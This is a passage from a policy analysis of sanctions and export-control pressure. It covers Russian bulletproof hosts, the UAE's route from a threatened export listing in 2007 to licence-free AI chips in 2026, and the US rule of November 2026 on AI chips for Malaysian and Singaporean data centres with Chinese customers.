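Even so, some Russian hosts rely on networks in Europe. VSquare, an investigative journalism site, quotes a complaint by Qurium, a Swedish non-profit, that the German company Aurologic was supplying connectivity to Aeza. The EU had not sanctioned Aeza when VSquare published its article, so European law did not yet forbid this. Qurium added that whenever the US Treasury sanctions a host, the host's equipment and addresses pass to new companies "within days".

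WorkTitans was especially vulnerable to being cut off. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2026), the website Krebs now runs, all of WorkTitans' traffic went through one Dutch company, MIRhosting, although its entry in the European address register named several big international carriers. The EU had not sanctioned MIRhosting either.

### Raids in the Netherlands

On 18 May 2026, almost a year after the EU listed Stark, Dutch financial investigators arrested two men linked to WorkTitans and MIRhosting. They searched three businesses and two data centres and took more than 800 servers. THE.Hosting's customers then received a message saying the data on their servers was lost. According to Willkie (2026), the investigators believe that WorkTitans was a front for those under sanctions and that MIRhosting helped by connecting its servers to the internet.

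MIRhosting's founder, Andrey Nesterenko, is one of the two. He denies evading sanctions and says that WorkTitans had taken over the hardware and customers before the EU acted. Registration records show Stark's addresses passing to WorkTitans from 29 May 2025, after the listing, but do not show who owned the machines. The Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant found that the two companies' networks were the most used in pro-Russian attacks on Danish government bodies in November 2025. MIRhosting says it saw no sign of this in its traffic.

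The EU's sanctions made the raids possible, because it is a crime in the Netherlands to provide economic resources to a sanctioned company. Researchers had watched the network operate under a new name for a year before the Netherlands, a host state willing to act, seized 800 machines in a day. Dutch police had no power over the addresses that Stark had moved to Moscow.

Dutch police also helped the FBI act against Virtualine in October 2026. TechRadar reported that they raided a data centre in Limburg, seized dozens of physical servers and obtained information on more than 3,000 customers, while the FBI took over Virtualine's main web address. The authorities announced no arrests. Within hours, Virtualine wrote in an open letter on a second site that it could rebrand and continue operating, perhaps in less than a day.

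This boast was probably justified. TRM Labs, which traces cryptocurrency, cautioned that the operation had disrupted Virtualine without shutting it down, because customers might still be able to reach the remaining servers, according to the Computer Crime Research Center's *FBI Seizes Domain of Bulletproof Hosting Provider Virtualine* (2026). TRM also found that Virtualine had received nearly a fifth of the criminal money sent to the bulletproof hosts it tracked in 2026, so even a temporary closure would affect a large part of the market.

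Help Net Security's report suggests that such hosts are under more strain than before. Silent Push found that the network Virtualine had been using was barely visible to other networks, which is usually a sign of serious trouble. It also counted 50 bulletproof hosts that had recently lost their network numbers. A host can replace a lost number, as Aeza's use of Hypercore suggests, but it then has to get new upstream networks to carry its traffic.

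### When Russia arrests a host's owners itself

Russia can act against a bulletproof host when it wants to. In the spring of 2025, before the American sanctions, Russian investigators detained people who ran Aeza after finding that the company was hosting an online drug market that sold to Russians. An undercover Moscow policeman had bought 4.19 grams of mephedrone, a stimulant, through the market, according to Qurium's *Disinformation, Malware and Drugs*. The authorities accused those detained of forming a criminal organisation and illegal banking.

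Aeza's other customers included Doppelganger, a pro-Russian influence operation aimed at foreign audiences, according to The Hacker News' *Russian Bulletproof Hosting* (2025). There is no sign that the Russian authorities objected to Aeza hosting it. Unlike the drug market, Doppelganger did not harm people in Russia. The arrests did not close the company, which was still operating when the United States sanctioned it in July.

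Other governments could give Russia a reason to care about harm to foreigners only when Russia wanted something from them. In 2007 it wanted to join the WTO, and in January 2022 it wanted concessions over NATO. The governments that sanctioned Aeza and Media Land in 2025 offered Russia nothing in return for closing them, and had little they were willing to offer while the war in Ukraine continued. They could make business harder for the hosts' foreign partners and seize machines in countries such as the Netherlands, but the servers in Russia were safe unless the Russian government acted against them.

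## The United Arab Emirates: from a threatened export listing to approved AI chips, 2007–2026

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) wants a lot from the United States, which gives Washington far more leverage over it than over Russia's web hosts. In 2007 American officials considered listing countries that let sensitive goods pass to America's enemies, and the UAE looked like the main target. It promised an export-control law and escaped the listing. In July 2026 the United States let the Emirati government and two Emirati companies buy advanced AI chips without a licence. American officials attribute the decision to the UAE's support against Iran and its efforts to protect American technology, but critics suspect that the UAE bought the privilege.

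### Dubai as a transit point

Dubai, the UAE's commercial centre, lies across the Gulf from Iran and earns much of its income by re-exporting other countries' goods. This trade makes it easy to divert controlled goods, that is, to pass them to a user or country for which no licence was given. An American company can sell electronics to a Dubai trader in good faith, and the trader can ship them to Iran within days.

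The most notorious user of this route was Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had led Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme and secretly sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. His associate B.S.A. Tahir used a Dubai computer company as a front. In October 2003 German and Italian authorities diverted the BBC China, a ship carrying Malaysian-made centrifuge parts from Dubai to Libya. The UAE had no general export-control law at the time, which left much of the trade through its ports unregulated.

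### The threat of Country Group C

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the US Commerce Department agency that controls exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. It sorts countries into lettered groups, and a country's group helps decide which goods need a licence. On 26 February 2007, BIS proposed a new group for "Destinations of Diversion Concern" in *Country Group C* (2007).

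BIS would consider how much cargo passed through a country, whether its export controls were inadequate, whether it had failed to control diversion, and whether its government was unwilling or unable to help the United States intercept shipments. Another criterion was that the government was "not directly involved" in diversion, so the group was meant for trading hubs whose governments overlooked what private traders did.

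Under the proposal, more exports to a listed country might need licences, BIS might approve fewer licences or attach more conditions, and checks on buyers might delay other exports. There was no outright ban, but delay alone would have hurt Dubai, where traders compete on speed. The notice named no country and gave the public until 12 March to comment.

On 12 March the UAE's economy minister, Sheikha Lubna al-Qasimi, said that her country was approving an export-control law it had written with the US Commerce Department. She was "very confident" that the UAE would avoid the new group, according to Inside Trade's *UAE Develops Export Control Law In Joint Effort With U.S.* (2007). By the end of that week Christopher Padilla, who had signed the BIS notice, had told other American officials that the UAE would not be on the list. *UAE Moved From Naughty to Nice List* (Burns, 2007), a post on an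 export-law blog, quotes a Financial Times report that the decision followed al-Qasimi's talks in Washington and the cabinet's approval of the draft law.

All this took less than three weeks, so the threat probably hurried the cabinet along. The drafting had probably begun before the notice, though, because two governments could hardly have written a law together in the fortnight after it. The UAE also had its reputation to repair. A year before, opposition in Congress had led the state-owned DP World to give up the American port operations it had just bought.

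Burns half-seriously offered another explanation, though he had no evidence for it. He wondered whether Vice President Dick Cheney's office had made a phone call, because Halliburton, the oil-services company Cheney had once run, had just announced a move to Dubai. BIS never created the group, so it gave up its threat in exchange for a draft.

### How far the UAE enforced its law

The UAE enacted the law in August 2007. It allowed the authorities to ban exports or require permits for them, but the committee that was to run the system did not exist until 2009. In September 2008 BIS added 75 foreign companies and people, many of them in Dubai, to its Entity List, accusing them of helping to buy American electronics for Iran. Suppliers need a licence to send controlled goods to anyone on the list.

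Enforcement then picked up. In July 2009 the UAE seized a cargo of North Korean weapons on its way to Iran, and by 2010 Emirati officials said they had closed about 40 companies involved in smuggling dual-use goods. Meanwhile, the UAE was seeking a civil nuclear agreement with the United States that had to go before Congress, where some members wanted to make it conditional on an end to diversion to Iran. The agreement entered into force in December 2009. The prospect of American reactor technology probably did more for enforcement than the threat of 2007, which had already lapsed. The UAE also had its own reasons to fear Iranian weapons.

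The UAE was less strict when it had no dispute with the buyer. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, traders in the UAE shipped electronics to Russia, and the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added some of them to the Entity List. The UAE was on the Financial Action Task Force's grey list from March 2022 to February 2024. In October 2025, BIS's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) included one more entry under the UAE, along with 19 under China and nine under Turkey.

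BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE who works with the local authorities, and it now calls the country "a regional leader" in carrying out export controls. That praise appears in *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), the rule in which BIS relaxed its own controls, so BIS had an incentive to praise the UAE. Enforcement has clearly improved since 2007, when there was almost none, but Emirati authorities publish little about the permits they refuse or the exporters they prosecute, so it's hard for outsiders to tell by how much.

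### G42 gives up its Chinese suppliers

G42 is an AI company founded in Abu Dhabi in 2018. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. The company used equipment from Huawei, a Chinese manufacturer that has been on the US Entity List since 2019, and held shares in Chinese technology companies. American officials worried that chips sold to G42 would benefit China.

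In October 2023 BIS extended its licence requirement for advanced AI chips to dozens of countries besides China, including the UAE. In December G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. In January 2024 the chairman of the House of Representatives' committee on China asked the Commerce Department to consider putting G42 on the Entity List. A month later G42 said it had sold its Chinese shareholdings.

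G42 got its reward in April 2024, when Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined its board. The two companies backed the deal with a binding security agreement, which they had negotiated with the US and UAE governments but did not publish. According to press reports, G42 agreed to remove Huawei equipment from its systems.

The order of events is good evidence that the pressure worked. G42 had been willing to buy from both American and Chinese suppliers, and it changed course within weeks of the United States gaining the power to refuse it chips. No Chinese company could offer enough comparable chips to replace Nvidia's. It also helped that Sheikh Tahnoon ran both the company and the country's national security, so Washington had only one man to persuade. In Pakistan, by contrast, the government had to get new laws through a hostile Senate.

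It is unclear how complete the break was. Inspectors can check whether a Huawei server has left a building, but ownership is easier to rearrange. Press reports in 2024 said that Lunate, another Abu Dhabi firm linked to Sheikh Tahnoon, had taken over the management of G42's China-focused fund. If so, the Chinese investments remained with a firm linked to him.

Microsoft disclosed in November 2025 that it had American licences to ship the UAE chips equivalent to about 82,000 of Nvidia's A100, a 2020 model with roughly a third of the H100's speed. In theory, that many A100s running together at 40 per cent efficiency could reach California's "frontier model" threshold of 10²⁶ operations in under four months. So the UAE had substantial computing power on the way before the rule of July 2026, though Microsoft held the licences.

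### The 2025 framework

In May 2025 President Trump visited Abu Dhabi and the two governments signed a framework for cooperation on AI. They planned a 5-gigawatt cluster of data centres, starting with 1 gigawatt, according to *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morgan Lewis. Reuters reported at the time that a preliminary deal would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42.

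In return, the UAE promised stronger protection against diversion. It also promised to invest in, build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. Washington can check the second promise fairly easily because the money and buildings would be in America.

The Commerce Department also seems to have insisted on matching investment. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that the department had begun to approve chips for American companies' projects in the UAE after the Emiratis made concrete plans for that investment. In November the department let G42 itself buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. G42 had to give up Chinese suppliers in 2024, and by 2025 the conditions for getting chips also included a large investment in the United States.

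### What the July 2026 rule changed

On 10 July 2026 BIS removed the UAE from two country groups for countries that raise concerns about missiles or chemical and biological weapons. It added the UAE to Country Group A:5, which includes NATO countries and other allies. The UAE is the only member of A:5 outside the multilateral export-control regimes, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US makes it easier to export certain military items, AI chips* (2026). Israel and Saudi Arabia are not in the group.

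Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026), another law firm's briefing, explains that for most goods BIS only gave exporters wider use of licence exceptions, which let them ship without applying for a licence if they meet set conditions. The briefing objects to press reports that made the new treatment sound like a general end to licences. The most important exception, Strategic Trade Authorization, covers only recipients in the UAE that BIS has approved.

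AI chips work in a similar way. BIS kept the licence requirement for the UAE as a whole and exempted the recipients on a list:

| Recipient in the UAE | AI chips | Strategic Trade Authorization |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence needed | Yes |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No licence needed | Yes |
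| G42 and its cloud company, Core42 | No licence needed until 6 April 2027 | No |
| The investment company MGX | Licence needed, but BIS will "favorably review" applications | No |
| State-owned and other companies | Licence needed unless BIS approves them | Only if BIS approves them |

BIS says that if G42 and Core42 fail to "become U.S. companies" by the date their listing expires, they will have to apply to stay on the list. Morgan Lewis notes that the rule does not define the phrase. Becoming American would presumably make it easier for American courts to exercise authority over the companies, though their data centres would still be under Emirati jurisdiction.

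A company that wants to join the list applies to BIS, which reviews its ability to follow the rules and its record of doing so. The commerce secretary must decide within 30 days, after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser. The rule gives no role to the Defense and Energy Departments, which normally help review export licences. BIS expects the change to eliminate only about 50 licence applications a year, but a single application can cover thousands of chips.

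In its press statement, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), BIS says the UAE has reaffirmed its promise to match its own AI build-out with investment in the United States. The rule sets no amount or deadline for that investment and doesn't make anyone's place on the list depend on it.

### The UAE under the November 2026 rule

Law firms disagree about whether the licence requirements for AI chips that BIS introduced in November cover the UAE. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says they do, with an exception for approved recipients. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) list only Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

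BIS's own summary, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), names the same five countries and says that their requirement is "in addition to the current license requirements". The UAE was already subject to a licence requirement, which until November rested partly on a worldwide requirement that BIS enforced for only some destinations. The new rule abolished the worldwide requirement, so BIS would have had to name the UAE separately to keep the July arrangement. Holland & Knight are probably describing this change. If so, little changed for Emirati buyers. Approved recipients can still buy chips without a licence, and everyone else needs one.

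However, BIS said in July that a place on the list does not override its restrictions on particular uses and users. The November rule added a restriction on data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, so G42 would need a licence for chips meant for that business. BIS also warned that it might downgrade countries that tolerate evasion, which is similar to its 2007 threat, although the UAE now has a favoured status to lose.

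### Did the approvals follow the money?

MGX, the company whose applications BIS promised to review favourably, is a state-backed investor that Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs. In 2025 it bought a $2 billion stake in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance with a digital currency called USD1. World Liberty Financial, a company affiliated with the Trump family, issues USD1, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a CNBC report that ChinaTechNews republished. Each USD1 coin is supposed to be worth a dollar, and the issuer keeps the interest on the dollars that back it. At 4 per cent, $2 billion would earn about $80 million a year while the coins stayed in circulation.

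The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2026 that, four days before Trump's inauguration, investors backed by Sheikh Tahnoon had also agreed to buy 49 per cent of World Liberty for $500 million. When BIS published its July rule, Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the decision and called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify.

The White House has repeatedly denied any conflict of interest and says that Trump's children manage his assets in a trust. BIS gives strategic reasons for the July rule, citing the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner, which the Biden administration granted in 2024, and its help during Operation Epic Fury, the American and Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February 2026. It also mentions Emirati investment in the United States, which it values at more than $1 trillion.

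These reasons could well explain why the UAE moved up a group, but not why BIS singled out one investment company, MGX, and BIS gave no reason for this in the rule. Nobody has shown that MGX received the promise in return for the Binance deal, and the Biden administration had already licensed chips for Microsoft's data centres in the UAE. But a government that wanted to avoid the suspicion could have let MGX apply like everyone else.

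### Pressure or purchase?

If threats and rewards changed the UAE's conduct, it should have given up something it would otherwise have kept, while the United States was still withholding something. G42's break with Huawei fits this pattern well. The 2007 law is a weaker example because the Emiratis were probably already drafting it, and the United States withdrew its threat before the law had been enforced.

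If the UAE simply bought access to the chips, approvals should have followed its payments more closely than its proof of good conduct. The October 2025 licences fit this pattern, if Bloomberg's account is right. The July rule partly fits, though BIS also had a military ally to reward. I see little evidence in the record that better export controls determined when either was issued. They may have been a minimum requirement, since even a rich ally would have struggled to get these chips while its main AI company still had a lot of Huawei equipment.

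The promises that matter most for AI are also the hardest to check. American officials can count the chips in an Abu Dhabi data centre, but they have to rely on the operator's records to learn who rents the chips and what the renters use them for. American operators such as Microsoft have to answer to American courts for what they report, while G42, at least until it becomes an American company, answers mainly to Sheikh Tahnoon.

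Offering chips to a state that hosts AI also has a drawback, because each shipment adds to the computing power that outsiders may later want restricted. The chips already in Abu Dhabi will keep working for years even if the two governments fall out. The United States can still refuse new ones, which gives it leverage over any operator that wants to keep up with its rivals. So far it has used that leverage to keep Chinese companies out and to attract investment. The July rule does not require the UAE to join an AI agreement or limit what anyone trains there.

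Morgan Lewis expects the rule to become the template if Washington offers similar treatment to other Gulf states or strategic partners. BIS must decide by 6 April 2027 whether to let G42's approval lapse, which will be the first real test of the arrangement.

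## Malaysia and Singapore: American licences for data centres with Chinese customers

Like the UAE, Malaysia and Singapore need American chips for their data centres, but some of those data centres have served Chinese technology companies. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department announced that chips bound for data centres with large Chinese customers would need a licence. The rule took effect three days later. Malaysia told its operators to comply, and Singapore offered to help American officials carry out checks.

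### Why Chinese companies rented chips abroad

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and a year later it extended the restrictions to Chinese companies' operations abroad. It has since relaxed them for some chips. A Federal Register notice of January 2026 let sellers apply to ship chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China, as long as shipments of a product there did not exceed half of that product's American sales. By May, the Bureau of Industry and Security had approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, according to congressional data reported in HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations*. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained off limits.

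Chinese companies could still rent Blackwell chips in South-East Asia. The October 2023 rule barred exports of chips "for an entity" headquartered in China, but left unclear whether this covered renting them out (National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026). BIS had earlier advised that renting out computing capacity fell outside its rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and it took eighteen months to issue a replacement. Meanwhile, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were regularly among the ten biggest importers of American AI chips.

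One Chinese company reportedly sent engineers to Malaysia with 80 terabytes of training data, according to Mondaq's *Post-Recission*. The engineers planned to train models there on American-made chips and take the models back to China. A finished model can be a file of a few hundred gigabytes, far smaller than the training data.

### Megaspeed: suspicions and findings

Megaspeed, a Singapore firm that rents out computing power, is the best-known company in this business. It began in 2015 as 7Road International, an offshoot of a Chinese gaming company, and changed its name in March 2023. Its assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, according to business filings cited in Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026). By November 2025 Megaspeed and its affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, according to a Bloomberg figure cited in HeadTopics' *Megaspeed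 Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions*. Megaspeed was Nvidia's largest customer in South-East Asia.

American investigators suspect that some of Megaspeed's chips went to China, which would have broken US export rules. Newspapers have also reported that Megaspeed ran chips in South-East Asia for Chinese customers, which many companies believed was legal at the time. The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026) cites a New York Times report that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, operated Nvidia chips for the Chinese technology group Alibaba at a data centre in Johor. The data centre belongs to the Malaysian company YTL, which says it provided only space, power, cooling and connections. YTL also said it was "completely untrue" that its data centres had helped transfer chips to Chinese customers, as some reports had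 claimed.

Megaspeed denies diverting chips, and nobody has proved that it did. The US Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation, but no charges against the company had become public by November 2026. American authorities began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). The next month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal list of companies it would not sell to.

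On 23 November 2026 BIS added Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List, with a presumption of denial for licences to supply them. The notice cites a "significant risk" that they are or will become involved in diversion but does not state that any diversion took place, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out. One of the seven, Apex, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore, had financed Megaspeed through Speedmatrix, with Speedmatrix's computer equipment as collateral. Alibaba called the listing a mistake and said it had never diverted restricted chips, according to Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens*.

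The listing came seventeen months after Nvidia says it stopped selling to Megaspeed, so it probably blocked few sales of new Nvidia chips. But it makes spare parts and other American equipment harder to get. As in Libya's oil industry, existing equipment can keep running but will be harder to maintain.

BIS acted only after Megaspeed became a scandal. In autumn 2026, newspapers reported a personal relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. American authorities suspect her of spying for China, an allegation that Beijing calls baseless. Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November and returned eleven days later. The scandal probably sped up the rule but did not start it. Reuters reported on 12 November that Chinese companies were already trying to secure computing capacity abroad before the rule came out.

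### What the November rule requires

Under the rule's main provision, a seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre anywhere outside the United States that gives certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP. These companies have their headquarters, or an ultimate parent with its headquarters, in Macau or one of 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. A seller also counts as knowing if it is aware of a high probability that its chips are going to such a data centre.

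American rules measure a chip's computing power in total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the number of operations the chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on eight-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The limit is therefore 757 H100s, or three racks of Nvidia's newer GB300, with 72 chips each. Working on eight-bit numbers at 40 per cent efficiency, 757 H100s would take more than five years to perform the 10²⁶ operations that California uses to define a frontier model.

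An operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing its Chinese customers' chips between several buildings. BIS adds up the computing power of data centres that share resources and balance work as a single system, even if their only link is digital. Indirect access also counts towards the limit, such as when a Singaporean company rents chips to train a model for a Chinese one, according to The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026).

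The operator's duties continue after delivery. If a data centre buys chips for local customers and later starts renting more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies, BIS treats the change as a new transfer of the chips, and the owner or operator needs a licence for it. Anyone who supplies chips without a licence must warn the buyer of this requirement in writing.

BIS doesn't have the staff to watch every data centre, so it makes chip sellers question the operators. To show that it didn't know about Chinese use, a seller must obtain details of the data centre's checks on its customers, including whether anyone in an embargoed country owns or controls them. If the operator refuses or cannot provide enough information, BIS calls this a "red flag" and presumes that the seller knew, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. American banks similarly question foreign banks about customers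 like Huione. In both cases, foreign companies answer because they don't want to lose their supplier.

Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". BIS will decide on applications case by case. It exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts that a shop or social network shows its users. The operator must still report the customer, the amount of computing and the checks it carried out.

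A separate provision requires a licence for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". When BIS reviews applications, it will consider how well the country controls exports and how closely the country works with it on enforcement. These criteria are similar to those it proposed in 2007 for judging trading hubs. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States need no licence under this provision as long as the exporter files monthly reports, but they are still subject to the limit on serving Chinese customers.

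Under the rule, countries that "tolerate evasion" may also face restrictions on their exports to the United States, more licence requirements or a lower status in the American control system. BIS may put individual companies on the Entity List, and the commerce secretary can add more countries to the five. The rule also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, including its unenforced licence requirement for exporting the parameters of some AI models.

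BIS argues that part of the new policy was already in force, because the 2023 rule prohibited supplying chips to a data centre whose main user was a Chinese company. If so, some operators may have been breaking the law for years without knowing it. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past projects contestable. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier advice that appeared to allow rentals to such users, and notes that BIS had lobbied Congress for a law on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. A company that BIS punished for rentals made before November 2026 would have a good argument in court.

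### Malaysia's permits and disclosure plans

Malaysia has had its own export-control law, the Strategic Trade Act, since 2010. On 14 July 2025 its trade ministry used the Act's catch-all clause to require a permit for sending high-performance American AI chips out of Malaysia or through it. Exporters had to give at least 30 days' notice, according to Today Headline's *Malaysia controls AI chip exports as U.S. targets China smuggling*.

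The United States was pressing Malaysia hard at the time. Earlier that month it had announced a 25 per cent tariff on Malaysian goods and warned of higher rates for products that other countries sent through Malaysia, according to Ying Xian Wong's *Malaysia Tightens Rules on Movement of U.S.-Made AI Chips* in the Wall Street Journal. Washington was also reportedly drafting limits on chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand. An analyst quoted in the article thought the trade ministry was trying to avoid becoming a target of American chip controls. This is plausible, since Malaysia had little reason of its own to care whether American chips reached China.

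The Decoder's *Malaysia tightens grip on US AI chip shipments* said the policy effectively made Malaysia "an extension of US export controls". But it applied only to chips leaving the country, so a company could import any number without a permit and rent them to whomever it liked. Enforcement also seems to have been slow. In November 2026, when the permit rule was sixteen months old, the ministry said it had never given Speedmatrix an export permit and was working with customs to find out whether any of the company's chips had left Malaysia, according to Știrile ProTV's *Malaezia anchetează o filială Megaspeed, client Nvidia*.

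The permits did not keep Malaysia off the American list of five countries, whereas the UAE avoided a listing in 2007 with only a draft law. Malaysia had acted on chips leaving its ports, but by late 2026 the American government was also worried about chips that stayed in the country. A host government might conclude that making one concession only leads to another demand, although Malaysia's slow enforcement gave the Americans some grounds for asking again.

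Malaysia quickly accepted the new rule. On 18 November its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said data centres should comply and promised to inform all 117 approved projects once Washington had clarified the requirements. But he said Malaysia could not "simply accuse" data centre tenants of re-exporting chips in violation of American rules, because it had received no evidence that they had done so.

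After the Entity List notice, the ministry said that Malaysia's investment agency would advise every data-centre operator "not to host, lease space to, (or) provide services to" the seven companies, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms*. This advice went further than the Entity List, which restricts supplying the companies with controlled goods but does not require data centres to evict them. However, the ministry did not announce a penalty for ignoring it. The ministry also corrected BIS, which had listed three of the seven companies as Malaysian. One of the three, PT Megaspeed International, is Indonesian.

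The government also plans to make data centres disclose how much electricity they use and how many AI chips they import. A bill should reach parliament in 2027. According to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026), operators will have to declare only chips that fall under American export controls. They would not have to declare Chinese chips outside those controls, however powerful. The rules will therefore help Malaysia satisfy Washington, but they won't cover all the AI computing on its territory.

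Malaysia was willing to comply on the use of its chips but partly unable to. For now, the ministry knows little about who uses them. Johari said it had no details from operators about their customers in China. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, said that nobody had required operators to report this and that most had signed confidentiality agreements with their clients. Some could not report it in any case, because a colocation operator, which rents space and power to companies that bring their own machines, may not know who is using those machines over the internet.

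### Singapore's inquiry and its offer of checks

Singapore began investigating Megaspeed before the United States publicly pressured it over the company. In February 2025 its police and customs opened an inquiry into several companies, including Megaspeed, over possible false declarations in buying servers. In June 2025 American and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed's premises together and interviewed Alice Huang, according to The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation* (2026). Prime Minister Lawrence Wong later said that Singapore released her because there was "no basis for further prosecution". The inquiry into the company was still open in November 2026.

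As in Abu Dhabi, inspectors can count the chips but need the operator's records to learn who is using them. If Megaspeed's alleged offence was renting to Chinese companies rather than moving chips, inspectors could have found every server in place and still missed it.

Lawrence Wong said on 24 November that Singapore does "not enforce America's export controls" but does not want companies to use it to get around them. Singapore's police can pursue someone who lies to customs about where servers are going, because that is an offence under Singapore's own law. But a company that truthfully declares a shipment forbidden only by American law may have broken no Singaporean law.

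On 17 November Wong offered to help the United States check companies in Singapore. "We know exactly how they are deployed within data centres in Singapore itself," he said of the chips, according to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. If that is right, Singapore knows much more about its data centres than Malaysia does, though nobody outside the government has checked his claim. Singapore was offering information in return for an easier supply of chips. The same day, its digital minister and the head of BIS met and agreed to work on arrangements for "trusted access" to American technology.

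Outside pressure is less persuasive when the government applying it is slow to help with the investigations it wants. Singapore's home affairs ministry says the US Justice Department and the FBI did little to help its investigations despite repeated requests, especially in the case of Super Micro, an American server maker. American prosecutors have since charged three people associated with Super Micro in a smuggling case.

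### What the two countries could lose

Singapore accounted for 22 per cent of Nvidia's worldwide chip revenue in 2025, but only 1 per cent of the chips were in use there. Companies from many countries have purchasing offices in Singapore, and Wong said that the vast majority of the chips recorded as sold to Singapore never enter the country. He expected some loss of this trade but worried more about the chips that local companies and data centres use. The often-quoted 22 per cent is therefore a poor measure of diversion or of what the rule will cost Singapore.

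Malaysia has more at stake because it has attracted so much data-centre investment, nearly $100 billion since 2021 according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2 per cent of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. In The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026), a property consultant in Johor said that investors had not fled but had become "more selective".

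CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimated that the American restrictions could, in the worst case, reduce Malaysia's economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points. According to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*, this case assumes that data centres suffer six months of disruption and that developers postpone a quarter of the capacity under construction. Malaysia's economy grew by 5.5 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, so even the worst case would be hard to notice in the national figures. But the estimate covers only one year, and it would be too low if Chinese customers left for good and nobody replaced them.

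These figures help explain why Malaysia complied. Losing its Chinese customers would hurt some operators in Johor, but losing access to American chips would threaten the whole industry. American companies were also the largest foreign investors in Malaysia in the first nine months of 2026, with about RM60 billion (roughly $15 billion) of approved investment, compared with about RM38 billion from China. The second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said on 25 November, "We will comply." He added that mainly Western companies run Malaysia's biggest data centres, largely for their own use, so he may have thought that compliance would do little harm.

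### Objections to the rule

China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the rule, according to Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper. But the dispute did not stop Xi Jinping from meeting Donald Trump in Shenzhen three days after the announcement and calling for cooperation on AI safety. China may also have had less to lose than the rule's drafters assumed, since it is building its own chips and could still buy the H200 under licence.

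In Singapore the main complaint is unequal treatment. The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* warned of a "two-tier operating environment", in which local operators have to wait for licences while Amazon, Microsoft and Google do not. One reason for the distinction is that US courts can punish an American parent company for what a subsidiary does in Johor. But the exemption also gives American companies an advantage over local competitors. The newspaper thought this could drive customers in the region towards Chinese suppliers, which would reduce US leverage over them.

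Nvidia lobbied against the rule and said that limits on remote access would backfire on the United States, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). Nvidia sells the chips, so it had a financial interest in making that argument.

### Doubts about enforcement

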